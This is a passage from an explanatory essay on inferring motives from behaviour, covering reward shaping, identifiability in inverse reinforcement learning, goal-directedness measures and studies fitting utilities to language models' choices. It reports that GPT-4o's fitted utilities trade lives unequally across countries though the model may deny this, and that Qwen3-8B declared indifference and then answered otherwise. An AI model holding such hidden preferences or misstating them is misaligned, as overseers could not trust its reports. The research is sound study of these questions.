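| park to park | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| park to desk | 0 | −10 | −1 |

The second and third columns come from the first by potential-based shaping, the method Ng and colleagues published in 1999 for rewarding progress. The theorist gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

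Here a is the action and γ is the discount factor, 0.9. For the second column, the park has a potential of 10 and the desk has a potential of 0. For the third, both have a potential of 10.

Over a whole day the additions cancel, because Ana gains the potential of a place when she arrives and loses it an hour later. Only the potential of her starting point remains, which no policy can change. If she starts at her desk, going to the park and staying there is worth 10 under the first two reward functions and 0 under the third. Staying at her desk is worth 0, 0 and −10, and going back and forth every hour is worth about 5.3, 5.3 and −4.7. The third function gives every policy 10 less than the other two do, so all three rank her policies the same way.

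Her mistakes would not help us infer her motive either. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), so people make mistakes less often when they lose more value by them. A high β means few mistakes. Shaping lowers the value of every action available in a place by the same amount. The differences between those values stay the same, so she would make each mistake just as often.

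Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what an observer could learn from unlimited amounts of different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly those actions optimal |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action, if β is known | Shaping, and how reward is divided among chance results |
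| Preferences among lotteries over endless futures from one starting point | Shaping, the unit, and rewards for moves that can never occur |
| Noisy comparisons between stretches of any length, if β is known | Only rewards for impossible moves |

The lottery preferences in the third row are the kind of evidence von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed, but even these preferences don't separate Ana's three reward functions. Comparisons between short stretches of time do. If she likes the park, an hour there is better than no time at all, while under the other two functions it is neither better nor worse. An hour at her desk is worse than no time at all only under the third function. Ana might be able to answer questions about these comparisons, but she couldn't show her answers through where she walks.

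Noisy comparisons reveal more about preferences than perfect ones, because the frequency of mistakes indicates how strong a preference is, while perfect comparisons give only a ranking of the options. Inferring strength this way depends on the mistakes having exactly the assumed form.

The ambiguity about chance results can matter more in practice than shaping. Suppose it rains in the park half the time. A reward of 1 in any weather has the same average as a reward of 10 for rain and −8 for sunshine, so both explain why Ana goes. In a month with 90% sunshine, the second reward would average −6.2, so under it she should stay at her desk. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward may depend on the result of a move, a reward learned in one environment may be essentially unconstrained in another wherever the chances of each result differ.

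Shaping causes no such trouble, because it leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment with the same discounting. An engineer who wants a robot to do what Ana would do can ignore shaping. But someone who asks why Ana goes to the park has three different answers, and she could probably say which is right.

### Picking one reward

Several recent results describe the ambiguity more exactly or add a rule for choosing within it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a formula that gives every reward function compatible with a noisy policy π. Leaving out the time steps and setting β to 1, it is:

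r(s, a) = log π(a given s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the next state)

The agent's policy does not constrain the numbers v, which represent how good each situation is for the agent, so the theorist can choose them freely. For any choice of v, exactly one reward function fits both v and the policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result from finite problems to continuous ones. With a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, the reward is determined only up to shaping and changes to cases that never arise.

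*Efficient Reward Identification* chooses among the remaining functions by favouring rewards with a simple structure, such as those that are mostly zero. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule, which at least makes clear which reward the method is meant to estimate. Neither rule is evidence about the agent. All three of Ana's reward functions contain two zeros, so we could not learn whether she likes the park by counting zeros.

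Economists often use an anchor, an action whose reward they assume they know in every state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) traces this approach to a 2002 result by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. If we assume that an hour at the desk is worth 0 wherever Ana was before, only the first of her three reward functions remains possible, and she likes the park. If we instead assume that an hour in the park is worth 0, only the third remains possible, and she dislikes her desk. Either anchor gives a unique answer, but our choice of anchor determines the motive we were trying to infer.

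Kang also proves that the usual model of noise has two interpretations. In the economic interpretation, Ana always does what she most wants, but her changing moods add an amount the observer can't see to the value of each option. In the machine learning one, she receives an extra reward for being unpredictable. With suitable settings the two models predict the same behaviour, so the observer couldn't tell from any record of her actions whether she is moody or enjoys variety.

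Watching an agent in more environments can help identify its reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) reports that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that observing optimal behaviour under all possible dynamics can determine everything about the reward except its zero point and unit. This requires Ana to behave optimally. It also requires some restriction on rewards, for example that they depend only on where she is, because otherwise no test could rule out shaping.

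### Maximizer or minimizer?

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if we don't know how well the agent plans. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. A pair fits the agent if p(R) is the policy it follows. All of these pairs fit Ana:

- She likes the park and chooses the best policy.
- She dislikes the park as much as the first Ana likes it, and chooses the worst policy.
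- Nothing has any value for her, and her planner sends her to the park whatever the reward.
- She gets a reward for whatever she in fact does, and considers only the next step.

Any reward function can fit Ana's behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces her policy. Seeing her in more situations wouldn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every one. An assistant trying to help her couldn't avoid the risk by acting cautiously either, because whatever it did, there would be some reward function on which its loss was at least half the maximum possible.

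The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits can be used to compute the policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the policy's own.
2. The last two pairs on the list need little more than the policy itself and a line or two of code. They are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
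3. Adding two minus signs to the program for the maximizer produces the minimizer, so these two are about equally simple.

The lengths depend on the programming language, and someone could invent one in which the correct pair has the shortest program. But in any language with short instructions for such basic operations, simplicity doesn't distinguish liking the park from disliking it. Measuring simplicity by running time as well as length doesn't help.

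Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct description of a person is longer than the empty ones. Such a description would have to include the exact size of every bias. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The description would also depend on disputed judgements about what counts as a bias, such as whether Allais's choices are mistakes.

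A constructivist can say that the Ana who dislikes the park and plans perversely is the same Ana described in another notation, much as one can measure length on a scale that runs backwards. A functionalist can add that a state which reliably takes her to the park is not a dislike of it. Both answers are good, but they rely on an assumption about how wanting is connected to doing, and simplicity doesn't supply it. The sign of the reward also matters when somebody else acts on it, because an assistant that inferred the negative reward and tried to maximize it would keep her at her desk.

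Manipulation raises the same difficulty. If Ana buys something after seeing a manipulative advertisement, we can say that she now wants it, or that the advertisement made her act against what she wants. Either account fits everything she does if we pair it with a suitable planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside the agent for further evidence of its motives. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a hand that only an unlikely pair of tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, but Alice stays in. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and infer from his confidence that he will beat her. Her action is the same in both cases, but the calculation behind it is different. If Alice were a program, we could read which calculation she uses, but we would have to assume what the parts of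 the program mean, for example that a variable called "probability of winning" really represents that probability.

### Assumptions about planning

Researchers have tried to separate wants from mistakes by assuming more about how people plan.

| Method | What it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Early inverse reinforcement learning | The agent acts optimally | People often don't |
| Boltzmann rationality | Costlier mistakes are rarer | A repeated mistake looks like a preference |
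| Modelling known biases | Mistakes come from a list, such as impatience or false beliefs | A bias missing from the list distorts the reward |
| Learning the biases from data | The planner is close to noisily rational, or the rewards in some tasks are known | The added assumption may be false |
| Resource rationality | Mistakes come from using limited time and thought efficiently | Someone must specify the limits and what the mind is adapted to |

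Suppose Ana sets out for the salad bar every day, passes the cake counter and buys cake. Under Boltzmann rationality, a month of this is strong evidence that she wants cake. If the model allows for impatience, we can infer that she wants salad but gives in when cake is close. If it allows for false beliefs, we can infer that she thinks the salad bar has closed. Each model may fit her lunches equally well, so the motive we infer depends partly on which mistakes we assume she can make.

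Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that such lists depend on what psychologists have discovered so far. Learning the biases from data, as Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids a fixed list, but without some limit on possible errors, the method can't rule out the minimizer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour resource rationality as a unified account of biases. Armstrong and Mindermann object that theorists who redefine biases as good solutions to ancestral problems falsely assume that human goals are roughly those of evolution. That objection is strong against using evolution to fill in the reward, but weaker against using limits on memory and time to explain particular errors.

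These assumptions can be useful without being perfect, as the map example shows. But *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models are wrong in most applications, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that removing all ambiguity and error is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

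False beliefs can make a motive hard to infer even if the agent plans perfectly. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains that one pattern of behaviour can fit many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. But if we already know the goal, we can sometimes recover the model. Suppose a doctor chooses between treatments A and B. Treatment A can work only if the patient has a certain gene, and B only if the patient doesn't. We vary the probability of the gene and find that she switches to A when it reaches 40%. If she cares only about curing the patient, she must think A is 1.5 times as likely to work in patients with the gene as B is in patients without it, because 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1. If we don't know what she cares about, we can't rule out that she thinks the treatments are equally effective but values a cure by A more, perhaps because it is less painful. Jonathan Richens and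 Tom Everitt turned this method into a theorem about agents that do nearly as well as possible under many changes to their environment. The theorem takes the agent's utility function as given.

### How goal-directed is an agent?

Inverse reinforcement learning finds the reward that best fits an agent's behaviour, even if the agent has no goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how well a goal predicts the behaviour. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing mental states such as goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does.

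Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right. It runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. To measure how goal-directed it is:

1. Choose a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies range from always getting the cheese, through moving at random, to always avoiding it.
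3. Take the policy that best predicts the mouse's moves. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each move, minus the same average for random guessing.

Here the best policy predicts an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, and random guessing has log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum.

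A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the behaviour is accidental. They mention that one could give a negative score to agents that do worse than chance, which would mean assuming that agents pursue what they value.

If we don't know the utility function, we can try a whole class of them and keep the highest score. But if the class includes utility functions that depend on the agent's own actions, every agent that doesn't randomize gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting utility depend only on chosen target variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. A low score may then mean only that the researcher chose the wrong targets.

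The measure also doesn't reliably separate means from ends. Suppose the mouse's moves can affect its hunger tomorrow only through whether it gets the cheese today. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse must then score at least as high for cheese as for hunger, so a high score for cheese is no evidence that it wants cheese for its own sake. In one of their experiments, an agent on a grid received a reward for reaching any square in a goal region. As they enlarged the region, the agent's score for the true reward fell, but its score for the best utility function in the class stayed higher. The agent always went to the nearest squares, so it behaved as if it were pursuing only those squares.

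A later measure, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), separates willingness from ability. It compares an agent's performance on a given task with what its capabilities would allow:

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its capabilities − random performance)

For example, an agent building towers of a set height has to measure the blocks. If random building succeeds 10% of the time and the agent measures well enough to succeed 60% of the time, an actual success rate of 35% gives it a score of 0.5. An agent that does worse than random scores below zero. Because the score is relative to what the agent's skill allows, an agent can be fully goal-directed and still fail often. The researcher supplies the goal, so the measure can show how far an agent applies itself to that task, but not what else it might be trying to do.

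In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say that if a maze contains no cheese, every way a mouse can move is equally goal-directed towards cheese. This objection is weak, because every way of moving scores zero, as it should when the mouse can't affect the outcome. Their question about how specifically to describe the goal is harder to answer, since the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. They also point out that the calculations can become intractable when two mice's choices depend on each other.

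Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. They are right, but two researchers who use the same targets and model will get the same score, so the disagreement is about which targets to choose. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) accepts that behavioural experiments could identify a goal in principle. This would require an agent that is fully observable, maximizes utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and an observer who can design those environments. These conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

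### Four definitions of a motive

A reward specification defines what earns reward and how rewards are combined over time and across uncertain outcomes. The four ways of defining a motive differ in which of these two parts they assume.

| Definition | What it starts from | What else it presupposes | Reward specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference relation over histories | A ranking of all histories and lotteries over them | A list of possible observations, and the five axioms if there is to be a Markov reward | Derived, given a rule for adding up |
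| Utility fitted to choices | Observed choices | A description of the options, and stable tastes | Replaced by the description of the options and the permitted form of utility |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Observed behaviour | Usually a known environment, a discount factor, a planner and a rule for choosing among equivalent rewards | What earns reward is inferred, but how it adds up is assumed |
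| Goal-directedness | Behaviour, and the ability to test policies in the environment | Target variables and a model of noisy choice | Assumed if the utility function is given, otherwise replaced by a class of utility functions |

Only the preference relation requires no initial assumptions about reward. It can also distinguish Ana's three reasons for going to the park, because it includes comparisons between an hour there and no time at all. But nobody can observe all of these preferences. An observer reconstructing them from her behaviour needs assumptions about planning and belief, and so faces the same problems as inverse reinforcement learning.

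A preference-first definition of a motive is therefore possible, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. The other three give an observer something to calculate, but each calculation assumes part of the answer. Those assumptions may not matter for predicting where Ana will spend her afternoon, but they may entirely determine whether the observer concludes that she likes the park or dislikes her desk.

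### Are preferences constructed from values?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as basic, arguing that people construct them from values and reasons. They also think that a utility function leaves out the content of evaluative concepts such as kindness or courage, which guide people's decisions. When Ana compares the jobs in Lyon and London, she may ask whether the work is worthwhile and whether she would be letting her friends down, and then decide how much each matters, rather than consult a ranking she already has. If she can't weigh them against each other, she may never form a preference.

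One reply is that this does not undermine the representation theorems, which don't depend on where preferences come from. Abel and Ho speculate that any account of goals that relates to experience can ultimately be expressed as a preference relation. If so, a theorist could include Ana's values by describing histories in enough detail. But as with the child who swapped trading cards, we could not infer her reasons from her ranking.

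A better reply is that a preference can have causes and still explain what someone does. Once Ana has decided that she prefers Lyon, her preference explains why she buys a train ticket, even though her values explain the preference. This works well for settled preferences, but less well when she gets an unexpected offer from Lisbon and has not yet compared it with the others. Her values may already favour one answer, but a preference-first definition doesn't apply until she forms a preference, unless we assume that she had one all along.

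## Utilities fitted to the choices of language models

Researchers can ask a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots, to compare thousands of pairs of outcomes, far too many to ask Ana about. The answers give them something much closer to the full ranking that the representation theorems assume. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge as language models get larger. Later researchers have questioned how coherent the answers are and whether the models act on them.

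### From answers to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues described two outcomes, A and B, to a model and asked which it would prefer, allowing it to reply only with a letter. They usually asked each question ten times, swapped the order of the outcomes, and recorded how often the model picked each one.

They then fitted a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome x varies at random from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with average μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is:

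P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1 and a horse 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(0.6), so the language model should pick the kayak about 73% of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best fit the model's answers. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, the researchers asked about only some of the pairs, concentrating on those that seemed close in utility. They then tested the fitted utilities on held-back pairs.

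Adding a constant to every average leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same positive number. Thurstone's utilities are therefore as unique as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but their scale comes from variation in the answers instead of from gambles. If a language model never varied its answers, they would determine only the order of the utilities.

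Neither a theorem nor Thurstone's formula guarantees that the two scales agree, so any agreement between them is a substantive finding. Mazeika and colleagues tested for it by including lotteries among the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In larger models, the fitted utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes. The same was true when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, for example when comparing a Democratic victory in 2028 with victories by particular candidates.

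Larger models also did better on the other tests. Their fitted utilities predicted more of the held-out answers, and the largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

The most widely discussed result concerns the value of lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference if asked. The rate depends heavily on the fitted values of a and b. A difference of 2.3 between two countries' values of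 b gives a rate of ten to one if a is 1 for both, but only about three to one if a is 2.

### What a forced choice leaves out

A model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot report that it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but as with Ana's two job offers, a forced choice may hide an inability to compare the options. Averaging over the two orders can also hide a habit of always picking the first option, because a model with that habit will choose each outcome half the time and so look indifferent between them.

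Mazeika and colleagues tested whether wording matters by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the questions, changing the labels, and placing the questions after long passages about software. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated. But they report these checks only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and outcomes of similar value could still change order despite a high correlation across hundreds of outcomes.

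A model's answer may also be a guess about what the questioner wants. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) print the reasoning that one model, Qwen3-8B, produced before choosing between $20 and $30. The model alternated between reasoning that an AI cannot receive money and reasoning that the user probably expected it to take the larger sum. It settled on "Indifferent", which was an allowed answer, but then answered $30. One example can't show how common this is, but a researcher who saw only the final answer would have recorded an ordinary preference for more money.

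Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences of this kind extend to new cases. If Ana would take the job in Lyon over the one in London, she should still take it after it improves. The researchers had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each of 100 of Mazeika's outcomes. They compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes, asking each question 20 times. A better version should win at least as often as a worse one.

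In direct comparisons, the 15 models tested picked the better version 97.3% of the time on average. But when the models compared the versions with other outcomes, the win rate rose or stayed level through all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases. This figure ranged from 10.1% for a model without chat training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, which lets a model write out its thoughts before answering. Even so, a version's place in the sequence helped predict held-back choices for about 95% of the outcomes.

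A single different answer out of 20 can make a sequence fail this test, yet a model that ignored the improvements altogether would pass, because its win rate would be flat. The 59.5% therefore doesn't measure how often the models choose irrationally. It does show that most choices can be predicted well despite many small contradictions.

Ajayi and colleagues also found no steady improvement with size. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised all three scores but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Comparisons by size are hard to interpret because developers often train small models on the output of large ones.

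### Testing the axioms

Economists had already tested language models the way they test people. In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in four domains: risk, time, sharing money with others, and food. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5's average efficiency index, which measures how closely choices satisfy GARP, was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than that of human subjects in comparable experiments. The study used few budgets, each covering only two goods, so tests with more of both might reveal more violations.

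Tak and colleagues tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Their tests of transitivity and independence follow the axioms directly. To pass the completeness test, a model has to choose the same option when the order of the options is reversed. In the continuity test, the model chooses between $20 for certain and a lottery that pays $30 with probability p% and $10 otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 100, the model should switch to the lottery once and not switch back.

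Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not. But the prompts used to test continuity and independence included an instruction for the model to maximize its monetary gain. These two tests therefore measure how well a model pursues an assigned goal. That is useful to know before giving a model a task, but it doesn't show that the model has stable preferences of its own.

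Tak and colleagues also offered models bets on two urns, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and one with an unknown mix. Most models nearly always chose the urn with the known mix. This resembles what Ellsberg's subjects did, but it doesn't by itself violate Savage's axioms. The prize was always for drawing red, so a model that thought the other urn was mostly black would make the same choice. To rule this out, the researchers would also have to offer a prize for drawing black.

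*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) examines the scores behind a language model's choices. A language model gives every possible next word or symbol i a score uᵢ, then picks i with a probability proportional to exp(uᵢ/τ), where τ is a setting called temperature. This is the formula for Boltzmann rationality, with the scores as values and 1/τ as β, so the scores can serve as utilities. Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly for seven of their twelve models.

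This match between the formulas is guaranteed whatever the scores are, so it holds even for a model that answers nonsense. As with Maurice's holidays, the representation means something only if the utilities stay the same from one menu to another. To test this, Buchanan and Foster offered investment portfolios described by their expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer at once with a single letter. Here are five of them, with 1 as a perfect score:

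| Model | Prefers higher return with less risk | Transitive | Treats identical options alike | Unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

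All twelve models preferred a portfolio that was better in both respects, and their rankings were mostly transitive. But when both options were the same portfolio, most of the models nearly always picked the same letter. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both also changed how strongly the models favoured one of the original two over the other. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds of choosing one over the other.

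Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not. Unstable intensity matters little to an economist who needs only ordinal utility. It matters more for Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates, because Thurstone's method infers the size of utility differences from how often a model chooses each option.

The models also differed in risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return in per cent, R is μ² plus the square of the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another has 12% and 35%. For Qwen 3 (8B), with a β of 0.0031, the utilities are 6.6 and 7.8, so it should choose the second portfolio. Ministral 3 has a β of 0.0114, which gives utilities of 2.7 and −3.6, so it should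 choose the first.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement about coherence comes from how researchers treat the order of the options. For example, a model might pick the first option whenever two outcomes are close in value, and three different descriptions would fit its answers. Mazeika and colleagues would record the model as nearly indifferent between the outcomes. Tak and colleagues would count a violation of completeness. Buchanan and Foster would subtract the effect of position before testing transitivity, and report that effect separately.

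Results also depend on the subject. A portfolio that is better in both respects is easy to recognise, while statements about religion or personal freedom involve disputed values. In Ajayi and colleagues' experiment, models without reasoning passed 68% of the sequences about life and species but only 38% of those about personal freedom.

Finally, a model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Most pairs drawn from a long list of outcomes are far apart in value, so a utility function can predict most held-back choices even if it is unreliable for close pairs. Ajayi and colleagues' sequences contain many small steps, and one reversal is enough to fail.

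### Work for a preferred outcome

If a model really prefers one outcome to another, we might expect it to work harder to bring that outcome about. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first repeated Mazeika's method in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. In the first three, each outcome was some number of people or animals being saved.

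The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain. A rule of saving more people would also have predicted many of the choices between religious outcomes, since each model's three favourite outcomes saved 1,000 people and its three least favourite saved one. But the utilities still predicted 92.1% of choices between policies, where no such rule was available.

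Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, and reports on technical failures, and to translate texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two entries without knowing about the sponsor. They saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

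Leaving out ties, the work for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Zhou and Ackerman ran the same kind of comparison with other differences between the prompts:

| First prompt | Second prompt | First prompt's work won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
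| Direct appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |
| High-ranked outcome | Health care at a children's hospital | 48.6% |

The appeals to effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models were not already doing their best for the low-ranked outcomes, and the judges could detect the improvement. The harmful outcomes made the work worse, even after the researchers removed outright refusals, so the models did not ignore the sentence about the sponsor.

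Measurements of the texts were consistent with the judges' assessments. Appeals to effort made the failure reports about 66 words longer on average, while a high-ranked outcome added fewer than two words. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays did not change the main result. The researchers also tried tasks with right and wrong answers. On one set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% for a high-ranked outcome, 59.5% for a low-ranked one and 57.3% with no incentive.

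### What a defender could answer

A defender of fitted utilities could point out that the judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons, and that the confidence interval for the remaining 3,865 allows for a small effect. When Zhou and Ackerman divided these remaining comparisons into ten groups by the gap in utility, the high-ranked side won 57.3% of the time in the group with the widest gaps. This was the highest rate of the ten, but the rate didn't rise steadily across the other nine groups, so the result may be chance. An experiment using only the widest gaps would help to settle this. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

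A better reply is that many low-ranked outcomes were still good. Saving one person is worse than saving 1,000, but it gives a model little reason to write a bad essay. The harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the work, which looks like a preference affecting behaviour. However, the researchers chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, rather than taking them from the fitted rankings. The reaction may therefore be a trained response to harmful requests, unrelated to the utilities.

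The defender could also point out that an appeal to effort is an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. Its success shows that the judges can recognise better work, but not that a reward of any kind would produce it. Perhaps the models did not believe the sponsor's promise. Or perhaps they work to the standard the instructions set regardless of the reward, like a translator who does careful work whichever charity receives her fee. She still has preferences between charities, and would reveal them if someone asked her where to send the money.

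According to Zhou and Ackerman, Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused. The effects on how well models performed tasks were mixed or absent. The refusals are better evidence that the preferences affect what a model does, because they are less like the questions used to measure the preferences. When a model gives advice about donations, it is again saying which of several causes is better.

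These results support using fitted utilities to summarize answers to a certain kind of question. A constructivist can accept all of them, adding only that the summary doesn't cover essay writing. The claim that the utilities are motives has much less support. A motive has to explain behaviour, and in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment the utilities explained almost none of the differences in the quality of the work. The forced choices would fit just as well with a theory that the models care which answer they give but not what happens afterwards.

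Mazeika and colleagues also trained a simple formula to predict an outcome's utility from the activity inside a model as it processed the outcome's description. In larger models, the formula was nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices, so the activity contains information about those utilities. But it might represent how good most people would think the outcome is, without motivating the model's choices. To show that it acts as a motive, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the model's other behaviour changed too.

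Two of the teams changed models' utilities by further training. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to answer as a simulated citizens' assembly would, and Buchanan and Foster trained one to have a chosen attitude to risk. In both cases the new preferences carried over to choices the model had not seen in training. Neither team ran a test like Zhou and Ackerman's, so we don't know whether the retrained models would work harder for what they had learned to choose.

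### Training for consistency

Andrews proposes using representation theorems to evaluate and train language models. If a model's answers satisfy the axioms, some set of beliefs, some utility function or both can explain them, so a developer can penalize violations without deciding which beliefs or utilities are right. Andrews suggests three penalties. Each is zero when the answers are consistent and positive when they are not, except that the second can miss a violation when costs are exactly tied.

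The first penalty applies to beliefs. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to rain and a 50% chance to no rain. Those probabilities make 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 50p a fair price for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. Someone could sell the model both tickets for £1.10 and pay back exactly £1 whatever the weather. The penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per pound of total stakes, here 10p on £2, or 0.05.

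The second penalty is one minus the efficiency index for a set of purchases. The third applies Echenique and Saito's axiom to bets with unknown probabilities. It measures how many comparisons between payments of similar size must be ignored before the contradictions disappear. For example, on day 1 Ana bought 4 tickets for rain and 2 for dry weather although rain tickets cost more, which suggests that she thought rain more likely than not. On day 2 she bought 3 rain tickets and 8 dry ones although dry tickets cost more, which suggests the opposite. The contradictions disappear only if we ignore every pair of payments in which the larger is no more than twice the smaller, so the penalty is one half.

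Andrews would give the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as forecaster or shopper, because there is no obvious reason for its answers in different roles to agree. When Tak and colleagues told models to act as if they were even mildly afraid, the models stopped gambling altogether. A utility function fitted to a model's answers may therefore describe the role as much as the model. Within a role, Andrews would describe the same problem in several ways and count any resulting contradictions as violations.

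He warns that consistency does not determine which objective a model pursues. A model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function, so developers would need other ways to judge its objective. For example, Buchanan and Foster retrained copies of one model to have two different attitudes to risk, and a perfectly consistent investor could have either.

Training could also make a model's choices consistent without giving it a meaningful objective. The model could bring the second penalty to zero by following a fixed rule whatever the goods were, like the shopper who always splits her money evenly between apples and pears.
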